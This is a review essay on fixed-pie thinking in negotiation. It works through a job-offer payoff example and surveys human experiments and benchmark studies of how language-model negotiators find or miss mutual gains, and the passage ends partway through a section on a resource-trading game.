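# Do language model negotiators and mediators fall into fixed-pie thinking?

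## What fixed-pie thinking is and what it costs

Fixed-pie thinking is the belief, held without evidence, that the two sides in a negotiation want opposite things on every issue. The name comes from dividing a pie of fixed size, where a larger slice for one person leaves a smaller one for the other. Researchers have studied how people bargain under this belief since the 1970s. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, an article for managers, Bazerman (2003) counts it among the most destructive assumptions people bring to a negotiation. His example is Floyd Spence, a US congressman who was considering a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty that served them, and that "if it is in their best interests, it can't be in our best ...". By that reasoning, no treaty could be worth signing, because the Soviet Union's agreement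 would prove that the treaty was bad for the United States.

The assumption is sometimes correct. Only one athlete can win a race, and two people haggling over a necklace are dividing a fixed sum. But the assumption is usually wrong when a negotiation covers several issues, such as price, delivery, financing and timing, because the two sides seldom give these issues the same relative importance.

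Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now bargain on someone's behalf or mediate disputes, and researchers disagree about whether they make the same error as people. Some evidence suggests that they do. Other evidence suggests that the strongest models find mutual gains about as well as trained negotiators, or that models identify a profitable trade but then fail to make it. The same poor deal can have several causes, so distinguishing between these explanations requires fairly exact terms.

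### How to measure a deal

An issue is any single matter that the two sides have to settle. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) built bargaining games for language models in which each player has a private payoff table, which lists the points that each possible settlement of each issue would bring. They give the example of Alice and Bob sharing a pizza. If both are hungry, the number of slices each gets is a distributive issue, because whatever Alice gets, Bob loses. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a compatible issue, meaning both sides want the same outcome, whether or not they know it.

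Now suppose that Alice is much hungrier than Bob, while Bob loves a thick crust and Alice only slightly prefers a thin one. Bob can give up some slices in return for a thick crust, and both enjoy their dinner more. Logrolling means giving way like this on an issue one cares less about in return for gains on an issue one cares about more. *Compromise and logroll* (Froman and Cohen, 1970) compared the efficiency of logrolling with that of compromise. An integrative deal is any deal that uses differences like these, or agreements like the one about cheese, to raise the two sides' combined total.

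What a deal is worth also depends on what each side could get without it. A side's walk-away value is what it gets if there is no deal, and negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A job candidate with a second offer in hand has a high one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that sets language models to bargain over business-school cases, build their measures on this quantity. Write uᵢ for what a deal pays side i, and bᵢ for that side's walk-away value. Then:

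- Surplus of side i: sᵢ = uᵢ − bᵢ
- Joint gain: P = s₁ + s₂
- Efficiency: P / P∗, where P∗ is the largest joint gain the scenario allows

Value creating means raising P, and value claiming means raising one's own share of it, sᵢ / P. Most negotiators try to do both in the same conversation, which is a large part of why negotiation is hard.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. If a deal is not on the frontier, some other deal would benefit at least one side without hurting the other. Along the frontier, one side can gain only if the other loses. The fixed-pie belief is therefore false for the negotiation as a whole, but it becomes true once the parties reach the frontier.

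### A job offer, worked through

A candidate and an employer are negotiating salary, remote days and office location. Each issue has five levels, and each side has a walk-away value of 0. Each side sees only its own column of points.

| Level | Salary: candidate / employer | Remote days: candidate / employer | Location: candidate / employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 10 / 15 | 5 / 30 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
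| 3 | 20 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 5 / 5 |
| 4 | 30 / 5 | 15 / 10 | 7.5 / 7.5 |
| 5 | 40 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

The candidate cares most about salary and the employer cares most about having people in the office. Location is a compatible issue, since both prefer level 5.

Suppose they meet in the middle on every issue. The candidate gets 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 points and the employer gets 10 + 20 + 5 = 35, a joint gain of 70. The result looks fair. In a review of negotiation research, the psychologist De Dreu (2014) observes that solutions such as equal division seem moral and so draw negotiators away from better deals.

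If the two sides start from that midpoint, raise the salary by one level and cut remote days by one level, the candidate gains 10 points and loses 5, while the employer loses 5 and gains 10. Each is 5 points better off. A second such step brings each side to 45 points and takes salary and remote days to their limits. Moving the location from level 3 to level 5 then adds 5 points for each side, which gives each 50 and makes the joint gain 100. None of the 125 possible deals has a higher total, so P∗ is 100 and the midpoint deal has an efficiency of 0.70.

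To stop at 70, the two would have to believe that their interests are directly opposed. The candidate doesn't know the employer's points, so they assume the employer gives each issue the same weight but wants the opposite outcome, with up to 40 points for salary, 20 for remote days and 10 for location. Every possible deal then appears to contain exactly 70 points. The excellent package of top salary, no remote days and the best location looks like 50 points for the candidate and 20 for the employer, so asking for it seems outrageous.

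The employer makes the same mistake. It assumes that the candidate's priorities mirror its own, with remote days worth up to 40 and salary up to 20, and that the candidate dislikes the location the employer likes. To the employer, too, the same package looks like 50 for itself and 20 for the other side. Each party therefore holds back, as too greedy, a proposal that the other would gladly accept, and 35 each seems the most that either could reasonably hope for. Pietroni (2008) describes the general pattern, in which people who lack information about the other side assume that it values the same things in the same way, bargain as if their interests were completely opposed, and typically end with a worse agreement than they could have had.

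The mirror image contains two separate mistakes. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, called misjudging how much the other side cares "fixed-sum error" and misjudging which way its preference runs "incompatibility error", and found that the two appeared to be unrelated. They also lead to different scores in the job offer. Negotiators who recognise that they want the same office location but misjudge how much the other side cares about salary and remote days reach 80 points. Those who trade salary against remote days but split the difference on location reach 90.

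The deal stays at 70 points only if both sides miss the better package or the one who sees it keeps quiet. A candidate who reads the employer correctly can propose the trade, and an employer who would get 50 points instead of 35 has good reason to accept. Suspicion can still get in the way, since Bazerman notes that people tend to devalue whatever an opponent concedes, reasoning that it cannot have mattered much if the opponent was willing to give it up.

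Fixed-pie thinking matters little when it loses someone thirty points on a score sheet or, in Bazerman's example, leads them to settle for their second-choice restaurant with friends, but the losses grow with the stakes. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on lose-lose agreements and describe them as pervasive. Fixed-pie thinking also does harm in the longer run, as De Dreu's review associates value-creating agreements with longer-lasting settlements and less conflict later.

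### Reading an efficiency score

In the job offer, two people who have learned nothing about each other can reach an efficiency of 0.70 by splitting every difference. Choosing the level of each issue at random would also give them an average of 70 points combined. The worst possible deal (lowest salary, most remote days, worst location) still gives each side 20 points, for an efficiency of 0.40. Completed deals therefore range from 0.40 to 1.00, with 0.70 exactly halfway between.

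| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Efficiency | Could both still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest salary, most remote days, worst location | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Middle on everything | 35 | 35 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Middle on salary and remote days, best location | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Candidate gets their way on everything | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | No |
| Salary traded for remote days, middling location | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | Yes |
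| Salary traded for remote days, best location | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | No |

The split-the-difference baseline is the efficiency that the parties would reach by meeting in the middle on every issue, and it varies by scenario. If the two sides' priorities were more alike, so that each side's less important issue was worth up to 30 points instead of 20, meeting in the middle would give each side 40 points. The best deal would still give each side 50, so the baseline would rise to 0.80. Walk-away values also change the baseline. If both sides in the original example had an outside offer worth 20 points, the midpoint deal would leave each with a surplus of 15 out of a possible 30, and the same deal would score 0.50. An efficiency figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline, and comparing raw figures across scenarios is even less reliable.

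The table also shows that an efficiency below 1 does not prove the parties overlooked something both would have wanted. Two of its deals have an efficiency of 0.80. In the deal that gives each side 40 points, both sides could have scored higher. The deal in which the candidate gets their way on everything is on the Pareto frontier, so the employer can improve on its 10 points only at the candidate's expense. Only one of the nine deals on the frontier in this example reaches the full 100 points.

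### Four causes of the same bad deal

Fixed-pie thinking is a belief that can lead to an inefficient deal. At least three other things can lead to the same deal, so we can't tell from a finished contract worth 70 points which of them caused it.

In the account above, negotiators miss trades because of a wrong belief. Executives who had missed profitable trades in a simulated negotiation told Bazerman that they had not known such trades were possible. To establish that this belief is the cause, researchers have to find out what a negotiator thought the other side's payoff table looked like, preferably both before and after the negotiation.

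The candidate may also have no false belief about the employer's priorities but simply not know them, and not ask. De Dreu links this lack of effort to time pressure, fatigue and a personal impatience with open questions. Motivation to find out can also weaken a false belief. *Unfixing the fixed pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000) found that making negotiators accountable for how they negotiated weakened their fixed-pie perceptions. To learn the other side's priorities with little effort, Bazerman recommends making several offers at once that are worth the same to oneself. With location held constant, the candidate could offer a choice between top salary with no remote days and middling salary with the most remote days. Both offers are worth 40 points to the candidate, but the first is worth 40 to the employer and the second only 10, so the employer's reaction would reveal its priorities.

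Negotiators may engage in hard claiming even when they fully understand the deal. If the deal worth 50 to each side is on the table, such a candidate might still ask for two more levels of remote days. The candidate's gain would rise to 60 and the employer's would fall to 30, reducing the joint gain from 100 to 90. This is an extractive counteroffer, one that raises the proposer's gain while lowering the joint gain. Bluffing is also hard claiming, as when a candidate pretends that the office they prefer is a hardship and demands compensation for it. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, shows in a formal model that the chance to make misleading offers can produce an impasse in the early rounds. According to De Dreu, fear has a similar effect to greed, because negotiators who expect to be exploited keep their priorities to themselves.

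Economic theory gives reason to take this cause seriously. The Harvard economist Zeckhauser argues that when bargainers have private information about their preferences over several issues, getting them to reveal it honestly means giving up some efficiency. Some waste can therefore occur even among people who reason well and believe nothing false. However, Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, prove that self-interested parties reach efficient agreements in every equilibrium of their model, provided they know enough about the total surplus available and can make a sufficiently rich set of offers. Selfishness alone therefore does not limit a negotiation to 70 points, and much depends on what the parties know and what the rules let them propose.

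Poor execution or arithmetic can prevent a trade that both parties want, and this cause is easy to overlook. The parties may add up a package wrongly, drop a term from the final contract or run out of time. De Dreu describes bargaining over several issues as mentally taxing even for willing people, who have to keep revising their picture of the other side while weighing every new offer. In tests of language models by Zhu and colleagues, computational accuracy ranged from about 5% for one model to 100% for another.

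These causes can occur together, and they call for different remedies. Telling a negotiator that the pie can grow may help one who believed it was fixed. It will not help a negotiator who already knew that and was holding out for more, or one who can't do the arithmetic.

### Why haggling over a price cannot test for the error

Many bargaining experiments have the parties negotiate only a price, because such experiments are easy to run and score. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a ring and the seller would accept as little as $300. At $400, each side gains $100. At $450, the buyer gains $50 and the seller gains $150. The joint gain is $200 at any price between the two limits, so the parties are only dividing a fixed amount. Someone who believes that the other side's gain is their own loss is right in this case, so the experiment can't test whether they would also believe it when it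 is wrong.

Efficiency scores don't reveal fixed-pie thinking here either, because every deal scores 1 and every failure to agree scores 0, so an average below 1 measures how often talks break down. The losses from breakdowns can be large. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* estimates that bargaining over used cars loses 12–23% of the available gains from trade. That loss can't be attributed to missed trades between issues.

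Scoring in points instead of dollars can suggest fixed-pie thinking where there is none. If the candidate and the employer had only salary to discuss, meeting in the middle would give them 30 points together, against 40 at the top salary, for an efficiency of 0.75. Yet no other salary would be better for both. A scenario can test for fixed-pie thinking only if it contains at least two issues that the sides weigh differently, or an issue on which both want the same outcome without knowing it.

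Outside the laboratory, people can often add the missing issue themselves. In one of Bazerman's examples, a buyer and a seller stuck on price might agree on a larger order at a slightly lower price per unit. A negotiator who never looks for such a trade may well hold the fixed-pie belief. If an experiment's rules let participants negotiate only a number, they can't look for one, so the experiment measures how hard a person or a model claims value and how reliably they close a deal.

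## What experiments on people found

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had a way to study trades between issues. Pruitt and Lewis (1975) had pairs of students play a buyer and a seller who needed to agree on prices for several goods. Each player had a private table showing how many points each price was worth to them. Some goods mattered more to one player than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions across goods (logrolling). Because the experimenters had set the point values, they could calculate the largest possible joint gain and how much of it each pair missed.

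Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale (1985) turned the exercise into a market. Participants bought and sold refrigerators and could make a series of deals with different partners, negotiating delivery time, discount and financing each time. Delivery mattered most to the buyers and financing to the sellers. Meeting in the middle on all three issues earned each side $4,000, while trading delivery against financing and splitting the discount earned each $5,200, so the split-the-difference baseline was about 0.77. Deals moved closer to the full trade as participants gained experience, so people can apparently come upon such trades even though they don't start out looking for them.

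Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, credit the idea of a fixed-pie error partly to 1983 work by Bazerman and Neale. Researchers could not tell from deals alone whether negotiators made that error, so they began to record what negotiators believed about the other side.

### The blank payoff table

Thompson and Hastie asked negotiators to fill in the other side's payoff table. Someone who holds the fixed-pie belief will fill in their own table in reverse. In the job offer worked through earlier, the employer can get at most 20 points for salary and 40 for remote days, and prefers the same office location as the candidate. One simple way to score a candidate's answers is to add up the errors in the two maximums, and to check separately whether the candidate thinks the employer prefers the same location or a different one.

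| Candidate's guess about the employer | Salary | Remote days | Location | Error on priorities | Error on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own table in reverse | 40 | 20 | Opposite | 40 | Yes |
| Equal weights | 30 | 30 | Opposite | 20 | Yes |
| Right priorities, wrong location | 20 | 40 | Opposite | 0 | Yes |
| Accurate | 20 | 40 | Same | 0 | No |

At first, most negotiators expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They learned as they talked, mostly in the first few minutes. Negotiators with a more accurate picture of the other side did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never noticed that they and the other side wanted the same thing on some issue.

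In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie (1990) add that starting with the wrong belief need not hurt a beginner's results if the beginner discards it early. They analysed what people said while thinking aloud and identified six ways in which biased negotiators differed from more accurate ones after five minutes. Timing probably matters because early agreements are awkward to undo. For example, a candidate who settles on a middling salary and then learns how much the employer cares about office attendance has to reopen the salary discussion, which can look like bad faith.

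Accuracy and profit are correlated, but either could cause the other. Knowing the employer's priorities helps a candidate propose the right trade, but a candidate who proposes it by chance also learns those priorities from the reply. The blank table is also an imperfect measure, because people have to write something in it. A candidate with no idea what the employer wants may just copy their own numbers in reverse, which looks the same as a firm belief that the employer wants the opposite.

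When researchers instead asked negotiators after a role-play how much the other side had earned, only a minority of the answers fitted the fixed-pie pattern. Most people guessed that the other side had earned about as much as they had, and those who guessed accurately earned little more than those who didn't. In a follow-up, people tended to see negotiation in general as a fixed-pie contest but believed that their own agreements had given both sides about the same.

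These results conflict less than they seem to. In the job offer, a candidate who accepts the midpoint deal and believes that every deal contains 70 points will estimate the employer's score at 70 − 35 = 35. A candidate who assumes that both sides scored equally will also say 35, and both will be right. The two beliefs lead to different estimates only when the deal is away from the midpoint. At the best deal, where each side gets 50, the fixed-pie candidate would estimate the employer's score at 20, while the other candidate would correctly say 50, possibly without knowing anything about the employer's priorities. The blank table therefore detects the error better, because it covers each issue separately. But the low correlation between accuracy and profit still challenges the claim that the belief costs people money.

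Researchers can give a language model the same blank table. If the model shares the human error, it should at first fill it in with its own table reversed.

### Deals that both sides like less

The simplest test is a compatible issue, where both sides want the same outcome and neither has to give anything up. Thompson and Hrebec call the failure to agree on that outcome the "lose-lose effect". They define it as a faulty belief about the other person's interests combined with an agreement that fails to use the interests the two people share.

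The 32 experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Negotiators failed to notice a compatible issue about half the time and reached a lose-lose agreement about a fifth of the time. Many people therefore reached the right outcome despite misreading the other side. For example, a job candidate who expects a fight over location may ask for the best one anyway, and the employer, who wants the same one, agrees. An employer who wants to look generous may present this as a concession, so the candidate never learns that they both wanted the same location.

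The opposite mismatch also occurs. Thompson and Hrebec report that people sometimes settle for less even when they know that their interests are compatible.

### Why the belief lasts

Many people finish a negotiation still believing the pie is fixed, even though a few minutes of talk can correct that belief. *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode* (Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft, 1995) examines a disagreement about how fixed-pie expectations harm negotiations. Negotiators who expect total opposition may lack information because they never ask about the other side's priorities, or they may hear the relevant facts and fail to use them. For example, when an employer says "we really need people in the office", a candidate could treat this as a clue to a trade or as one more demand to resist.

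The accountability experiments in *Unfixing the fixed pie* bear on this disagreement. In the first experiment, accountability weakened the fixed-pie belief and led to more integrative agreements, but the accountable negotiators might simply have asked more questions. The second experiment therefore held the exchange of information constant. Accountable negotiators still revised their perceptions, so at least part of the error must come from how people use information they already have. The experiment also found that accountability had its effect while negotiators were taking in information about outcomes. This supports a motivational account, in which people fall back on the fixed-pie assumption when they have little reason to think harder and can drop it when they do.

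The subject of a negotiation also affects how strongly people see it as a fixed pie. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) compared conflicts over interests with conflicts over ideas, including disagreements about values, and found stronger fixed-pie perceptions in negotiations about interests. This is somewhat surprising, since disputes over values have a reputation for being harder to settle, but interests such as money and time off are easy to picture as a quantity that two people have to divide.

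Richard Larrick and George Wu found a reason why experience often fails to correct fixed-pie belief. In three studies of haggling over a price, reported in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, negotiators consistently underestimated the distance between the two sides' limits. According to Medical Xpress, in *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), groups of 156 to 266 business students at the University of Chicago played a motorcycle manufacturer and a parts supplier and bargained for 45 minutes over the price of the parts. On average, the students thought they had captured 56 to 72% of the available gain, but they had captured 50%, since both sides can't take more than half. The error appeared even in the third study, where the researchers paid students for accurate estimates of the other side's limit.

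Larrick and Wu call their explanation asymmetric disconfirmation, which means that negotiators discover some of their mistakes but not others. In the earlier ring example, the buyer would pay up to $500 and the seller would accept as little as $300. Suppose half of all buyers guess that the seller's limit is $250 and the other half guess $350, so the average guess is correct. The buyers who guessed $250 offer that amount, the seller refuses, and they correct their estimate to about $300. The buyers who guessed $350 offer that amount, the seller accepts, and they learn nothing. The average estimate has now risen from $300 to $325, so although nobody reasoned badly, the buyers as a group are biased and think, on average, that there was $175 to share instead of $200.

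This small-pie bias is a different error from overlooking a trade between issues, because it concerns a single price, where the pie really is fixed and people misjudge its size. However, Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* notes that Larrick and Wu suspected something similar happens with trades, with negotiators overestimating how many mutually beneficial trades they have found. They offered this as speculation, but it is plausible, because a candidate who leaves with 35 points gets no signal that 50 were available, and the employer, who also got 35, has no reason to complain.

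Culture may also play a part. Gelfand and Christakopoulou (1999) had American students negotiate with Greek students and found that, by the end, the Americans understood the other side's interests less well than the Greeks did. The researchers had expected this because they thought a more individualistic culture encourages people to focus on their own needs. The comparison is weak evidence for a general theory of culture, since Americans and Greeks differ in many other ways, but it suggests that results from American participants may not hold for people everywhere.

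The fixed-pie belief may also be part of a wider tendency to doubt that trade benefits both sides. In *Win–win denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) asked people about ordinary purchases. Many denied that both parties benefited, and respondents consistently saw buyers as less likely to gain than sellers. In one example from the supplementary materials, Jenny pays Anne $8 for a bottle of olive oil. Only 46.5% of respondents judged that both women were better off, while 34.9% thought that only Anne had gained. When Sam bought a Toyota for $33,000, 39.5% thought that only the dealer had benefited, and the average rating was that Sam was almost exactly as well off as before. Respondents were more positive about a haircut, which 60.5% thought benefited both sides.

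Johnson and colleagues attribute this mainly to two mistakes. People confuse wealth with money, so whoever ends up with the cash seems to have won. They also forget that buyers have reasons for what they buy. Sam presumably bought the Toyota because he wanted it more than the $33,000.

Denying that a sale benefits both sides is a more extreme error than fixed-pie thinking in a negotiation. The candidate who sees 70 points in every possible deal still believes that both sides gain by signing, since each gets 35 points instead of a walk-away value of 0, and misses only the further 30 points. Someone who thinks Sam gained nothing misses the reason for trading at all. The respondents were judging other people's purchases, with nothing at stake, so their answers can't directly explain why negotiators miss trades, but they make it less surprising that negotiators start by assuming a fixed pie.

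### What helped people do better

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. The negotiators in *Unfixing the fixed pie* had to answer for how they negotiated. Representatives such as union officials answer to the people they bargain for, and this can have the opposite effect. *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation* (2000) found that time pressure made people less competitive and more likely to agree when they negotiated only for themselves, but more competitive and less likely to agree when they negotiated for constituents.

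Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one party was a team. In these negotiations, the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately than two individuals did. Private meetings among team members did not improve results, and teams of friends did worse than teams of people who weren't friends. Team members expected an advantage over a lone opponent but did not get one, which suggests that the extra people mostly helped to create value that both sides shared.

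Business schools usually teach negotiation through cases. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, gave business students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Some students drew an analogy between the cases, while others received them separately. The students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own later negotiations. In another experiment, undergraduates trained to compare cases proposed more optimal strategies and fewer compromises.

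Comparing cases probably helps because it makes students look for the principle the cases share, whereas students who read a single case tend to remember its details. For example, a student who has to say what a shipping contract between two companies has in common with a dispute between two siblings can then recognise the same principle in a job offer. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found the same advantage among teams, and students who analysed the cases separately did no better than students with no training. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, in *Learning and transfer*, report three more experiments, in the last of which more help with the comparison led to more use of the strategy. Comparing cases is the most often replicated of the remedies here, although the same three researchers ran all of these studies.

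A shorter intervention is to ask negotiators to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, separated this from empathy, meaning an emotional connection with the other person. Two of their three studies used the sale of a petrol station in which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so the two could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller would need a job after a planned sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers to run the station, so they could agree on a lower price together with a promise of employment.

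In the second study, 76 pairs of MBA students negotiated this sale. The researchers told some buyers to try to understand the owner's thoughts, some to try to understand the owner's feelings, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. The pairs reached a workable deal 76% of the time when the buyer considered the owner's thoughts, 54% when the buyer considered the owner's feelings, and 39% when the buyer did neither. The difference between the thoughts and feelings groups was not statistically significant. Sellers were happiest with their treatment when the buyer had tried to understand their feelings, and the researchers suggest that empathy may therefore be more valuable in mediation.

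The third study is closer to the job offer above, with a recruiter and a candidate negotiating eight issues. The candidate's bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while vacation time was worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. Splitting both issues evenly would give the pair 5,600 points, compared with 8,000 if each side got the issue it valued more, so the ratio is again 0.70. Two other issues were compatible and two were purely distributive. Only the recruiters received special instructions.

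| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint gain | Efficiency | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 0.83 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 0.89 | 22% |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 0.92 | 40% |

Recruiters who thought about the candidate's point of view created more value and kept more than half of the increase. When recruiters were empathetic, the candidates took all of the increase, and the recruiters ended up slightly worse off than recruiters given no such instructions, though this drop could be due to chance. A meta-analysis of 28 studies helps explain this pattern. Negotiators who cared about both sides' results reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but the advantage disappeared when they gave way too readily.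 Someone who concedes every issue at once doesn't find out which concessions were unnecessary.

Galinsky and colleagues measured deals and points but did not ask the recruiters to fill in the candidate's payoff table. Thinking about the candidate may have corrected a fixed-pie belief, or it may have prompted the recruiters to ask questions they would otherwise have skipped. The difference in joint gain between considering the candidate's thoughts and considering the candidate's feelings was too small to rule out chance, so the study is better evidence that thinking about the other side helps than that it helps more than empathy.

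Feedback is the obvious remedy for people who never find out what they missed. Thompson and DeHarpport (1994) compared kinds of feedback over a series of negotiations, and the negotiators who saw the other side's full payoff table learned the most. This agrees with Larrick and Wu's account of why ordinary experience teaches so little. A candidate who scores 35 can't tell from the score alone whether 50 was possible, but could tell from the employer's table. Outside a classroom, though, negotiators rarely see the other side's table after a deal.

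### Business students and points

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, many of them on negotiation courses. Galinsky and colleagues drew all three of their samples from full-time MBA students taking such a course, about 70% of them men. These students had an interest in bargaining and some instruction in it, but in the third study only 12% of pairs given no special prompting found the best deal. The general public probably wouldn't do much better. Experienced professionals might, particularly if they negotiate the same issues every week.

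Samples this uniform can hide differences between people. Thompson (1990) concluded in a review of the field, *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, that personality had little effect on how people bargain, but warned that similar participants and tightly controlled situations might be hiding its effect. The first petrol station study gives this warning some support. Pairs who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeing other people's points of view were more likely to reach a deal, though the study had only 35 pairs and the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

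The scored exercise is easier than a real negotiation in one way, because a payoff table gives the candidate the exact value of a day of remote work. A real candidate may have only a vague idea of that value and may change their mind during the talks. But the exercise is also harder, because the recruiter and the candidate in the MBA exercise had 30 minutes to settle eight issues. Real negotiators can often take a week, phone someone who has worked for the company, or come back later to improve a deal they have already signed.

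The experimenters also built joint gains into every exercise described here, because an exercise without them couldn't be used to study whether people find them. The results therefore measure how often people miss joint gains that exist, but not how often such gains exist in ordinary life. A shopper who assumes that the price of a second-hand bicycle is the only thing to discuss may usually be right, and in those cases will do just as well as a shopper who looks for a trade.

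## The case that language models share the error

People tend to start a negotiation by assuming that the other side wants the opposite of what they want. The simplest argument that language models share this error is that they absorbed it from text that people wrote. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tests 45 models for eight cognitive biases, starts from the similar premise that models tend to reflect human biases because they learn to replicate human language. The models' training text presumably includes a great deal of haggling, from scenes in novels to forum advice on negotiating with a car dealer, and in most of it a buyer and a seller argue over one price.

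A model could learn fixed-pie thinking without training on explicit statements that the pie is fixed. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a belief from text that shows only how a person with that belief reacts. Small models trained on the reactions of people with low self-worth expected negative treatment about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than models trained on the reactions of people with high self-worth. They also claimed a share 0.7 to 1.9 points smaller in negotiations. Training on text about thousands of buyers who resent every concession might teach fixed-pie thinking in a similar way. But the effect on negotiation was small, and the beliefs were about self-worth, so the comparison is only an analogy.

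Researchers then usually instruct the model to get as much as it can for itself. In the job offer, a sensible candidate given that instruction would look for the trade, which brings 50 points instead of 35. But the instruction doesn't mention trades, and a model that has learned from haggling may take it to mean conceding as little as possible on every issue, as though each were a price.

The argument from training text can also support the opposite prediction. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a review of software agents, lists creative compromises, framing and concessions among the tactics that models draw from human text. *The Worst Economists in the World* reports that nearly all economists agree that free trade benefits both sides, and the training text presumably includes economists' writing too.

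*Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tests several families of language models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences. In tasks about beliefs, however, advanced large models often answered rationally. Fixed-pie thinking is a belief, so this result suggests it should weaken as models improve. Training text alone can't settle whether models share the error, and how they bargain is better evidence.

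### Bargaining games with 2023 models

Davidson and colleagues tested six models available in 2023, mostly in mirror-play, where two copies of the same model negotiate with each other. In one game, the two sides wanted the same outcome on a single issue and only had to discover that they agreed. In another, they wanted opposite outcomes on two issues but differed in which one mattered more, so both could gain by logrolling. Each side could score from 0 to 1, and splitting both issues evenly in the logrolling game would give each side 0.5. The scores below cover only completed deals.

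| Model | Compatible issue: deals reached | Compatible issue: score | Logrolling game: deals reached | Logrolling game: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.53 |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 46% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.52 |
| Command (Cohere) | 60% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Command-light (Cohere) | 35% | 0.82 | 30% | 0.45 |

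Davidson and colleagues concluded that cooperative bargaining was the hardest part of the test. In the logrolling game, the models did little better than if they had split everything evenly, as people with a fixed-pie belief often do. Claude 2 also left much of the compatible issue's value unclaimed. GPT-4 captured nearly all of that value when it reached a deal, so it had apparently identified that the two sides' preferences matched.

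These models also had trouble with negotiation in general. Some could not complete games with more than two issues, and GPT-4's logrolling score is based on very few deals. A model that loses track of a third issue may well miss a trade because of lack of skill rather than fixed-pie thinking.

The experiment came close to testing the fixed-pie belief itself. Before each new offer, the model had to write down which offers it thought the other side would accept. Davidson and colleagues found that the model's next offer was consistent with that guess about 92% of the time for GPT-4 and 61% for Chat-bison. They did not report whether the guesses were right, so the results can't show whether a model assumed the other side's payoffs were the reverse of its own. All six models are now obsolete, and the scores are mainly useful as an early baseline.

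### Opening prices

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena and found that GPT-4 was prone to anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgements towards it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the games with six newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to test whether better reasoning had removed such biases.

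In the price game, the seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 units and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. Over 100 mirror-play games, sellers kept opening at 50 or another multiple of 5, largely regardless of their costs. The final price followed the opening price closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models imitate human haggling, we would expect this behaviour, since people like round numbers too.

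Part of the correlation may come from the way Ríos and colleagues measured it. They expressed the opening price and the sale price as positions in the range from the seller's cost to the buyer's limit. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every sale closes at 48. If the cost is 20 and the limit is 60, these prices are 0.75 and 0.70 of the way up the range. If the cost is 40 and the limit is 80, they are 0.25 and 0.20 of the way up. The two positions rise and fall together even though neither price has changed.

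In a price game, anchoring affects only how the two sides divide the gain. It could do more damage in a negotiation over several issues. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that final agreements in such negotiations depended heavily on opening offers instead of on what each side valued.

### A trading game with no joint gain

The resource-exchange game in NegotiationArena looks like a better test. One player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and both have instructions to maximise their total resources. Ríos and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently outperformed the other models when it moved first, which they present as evidence that stronger models exploit weaker ones.

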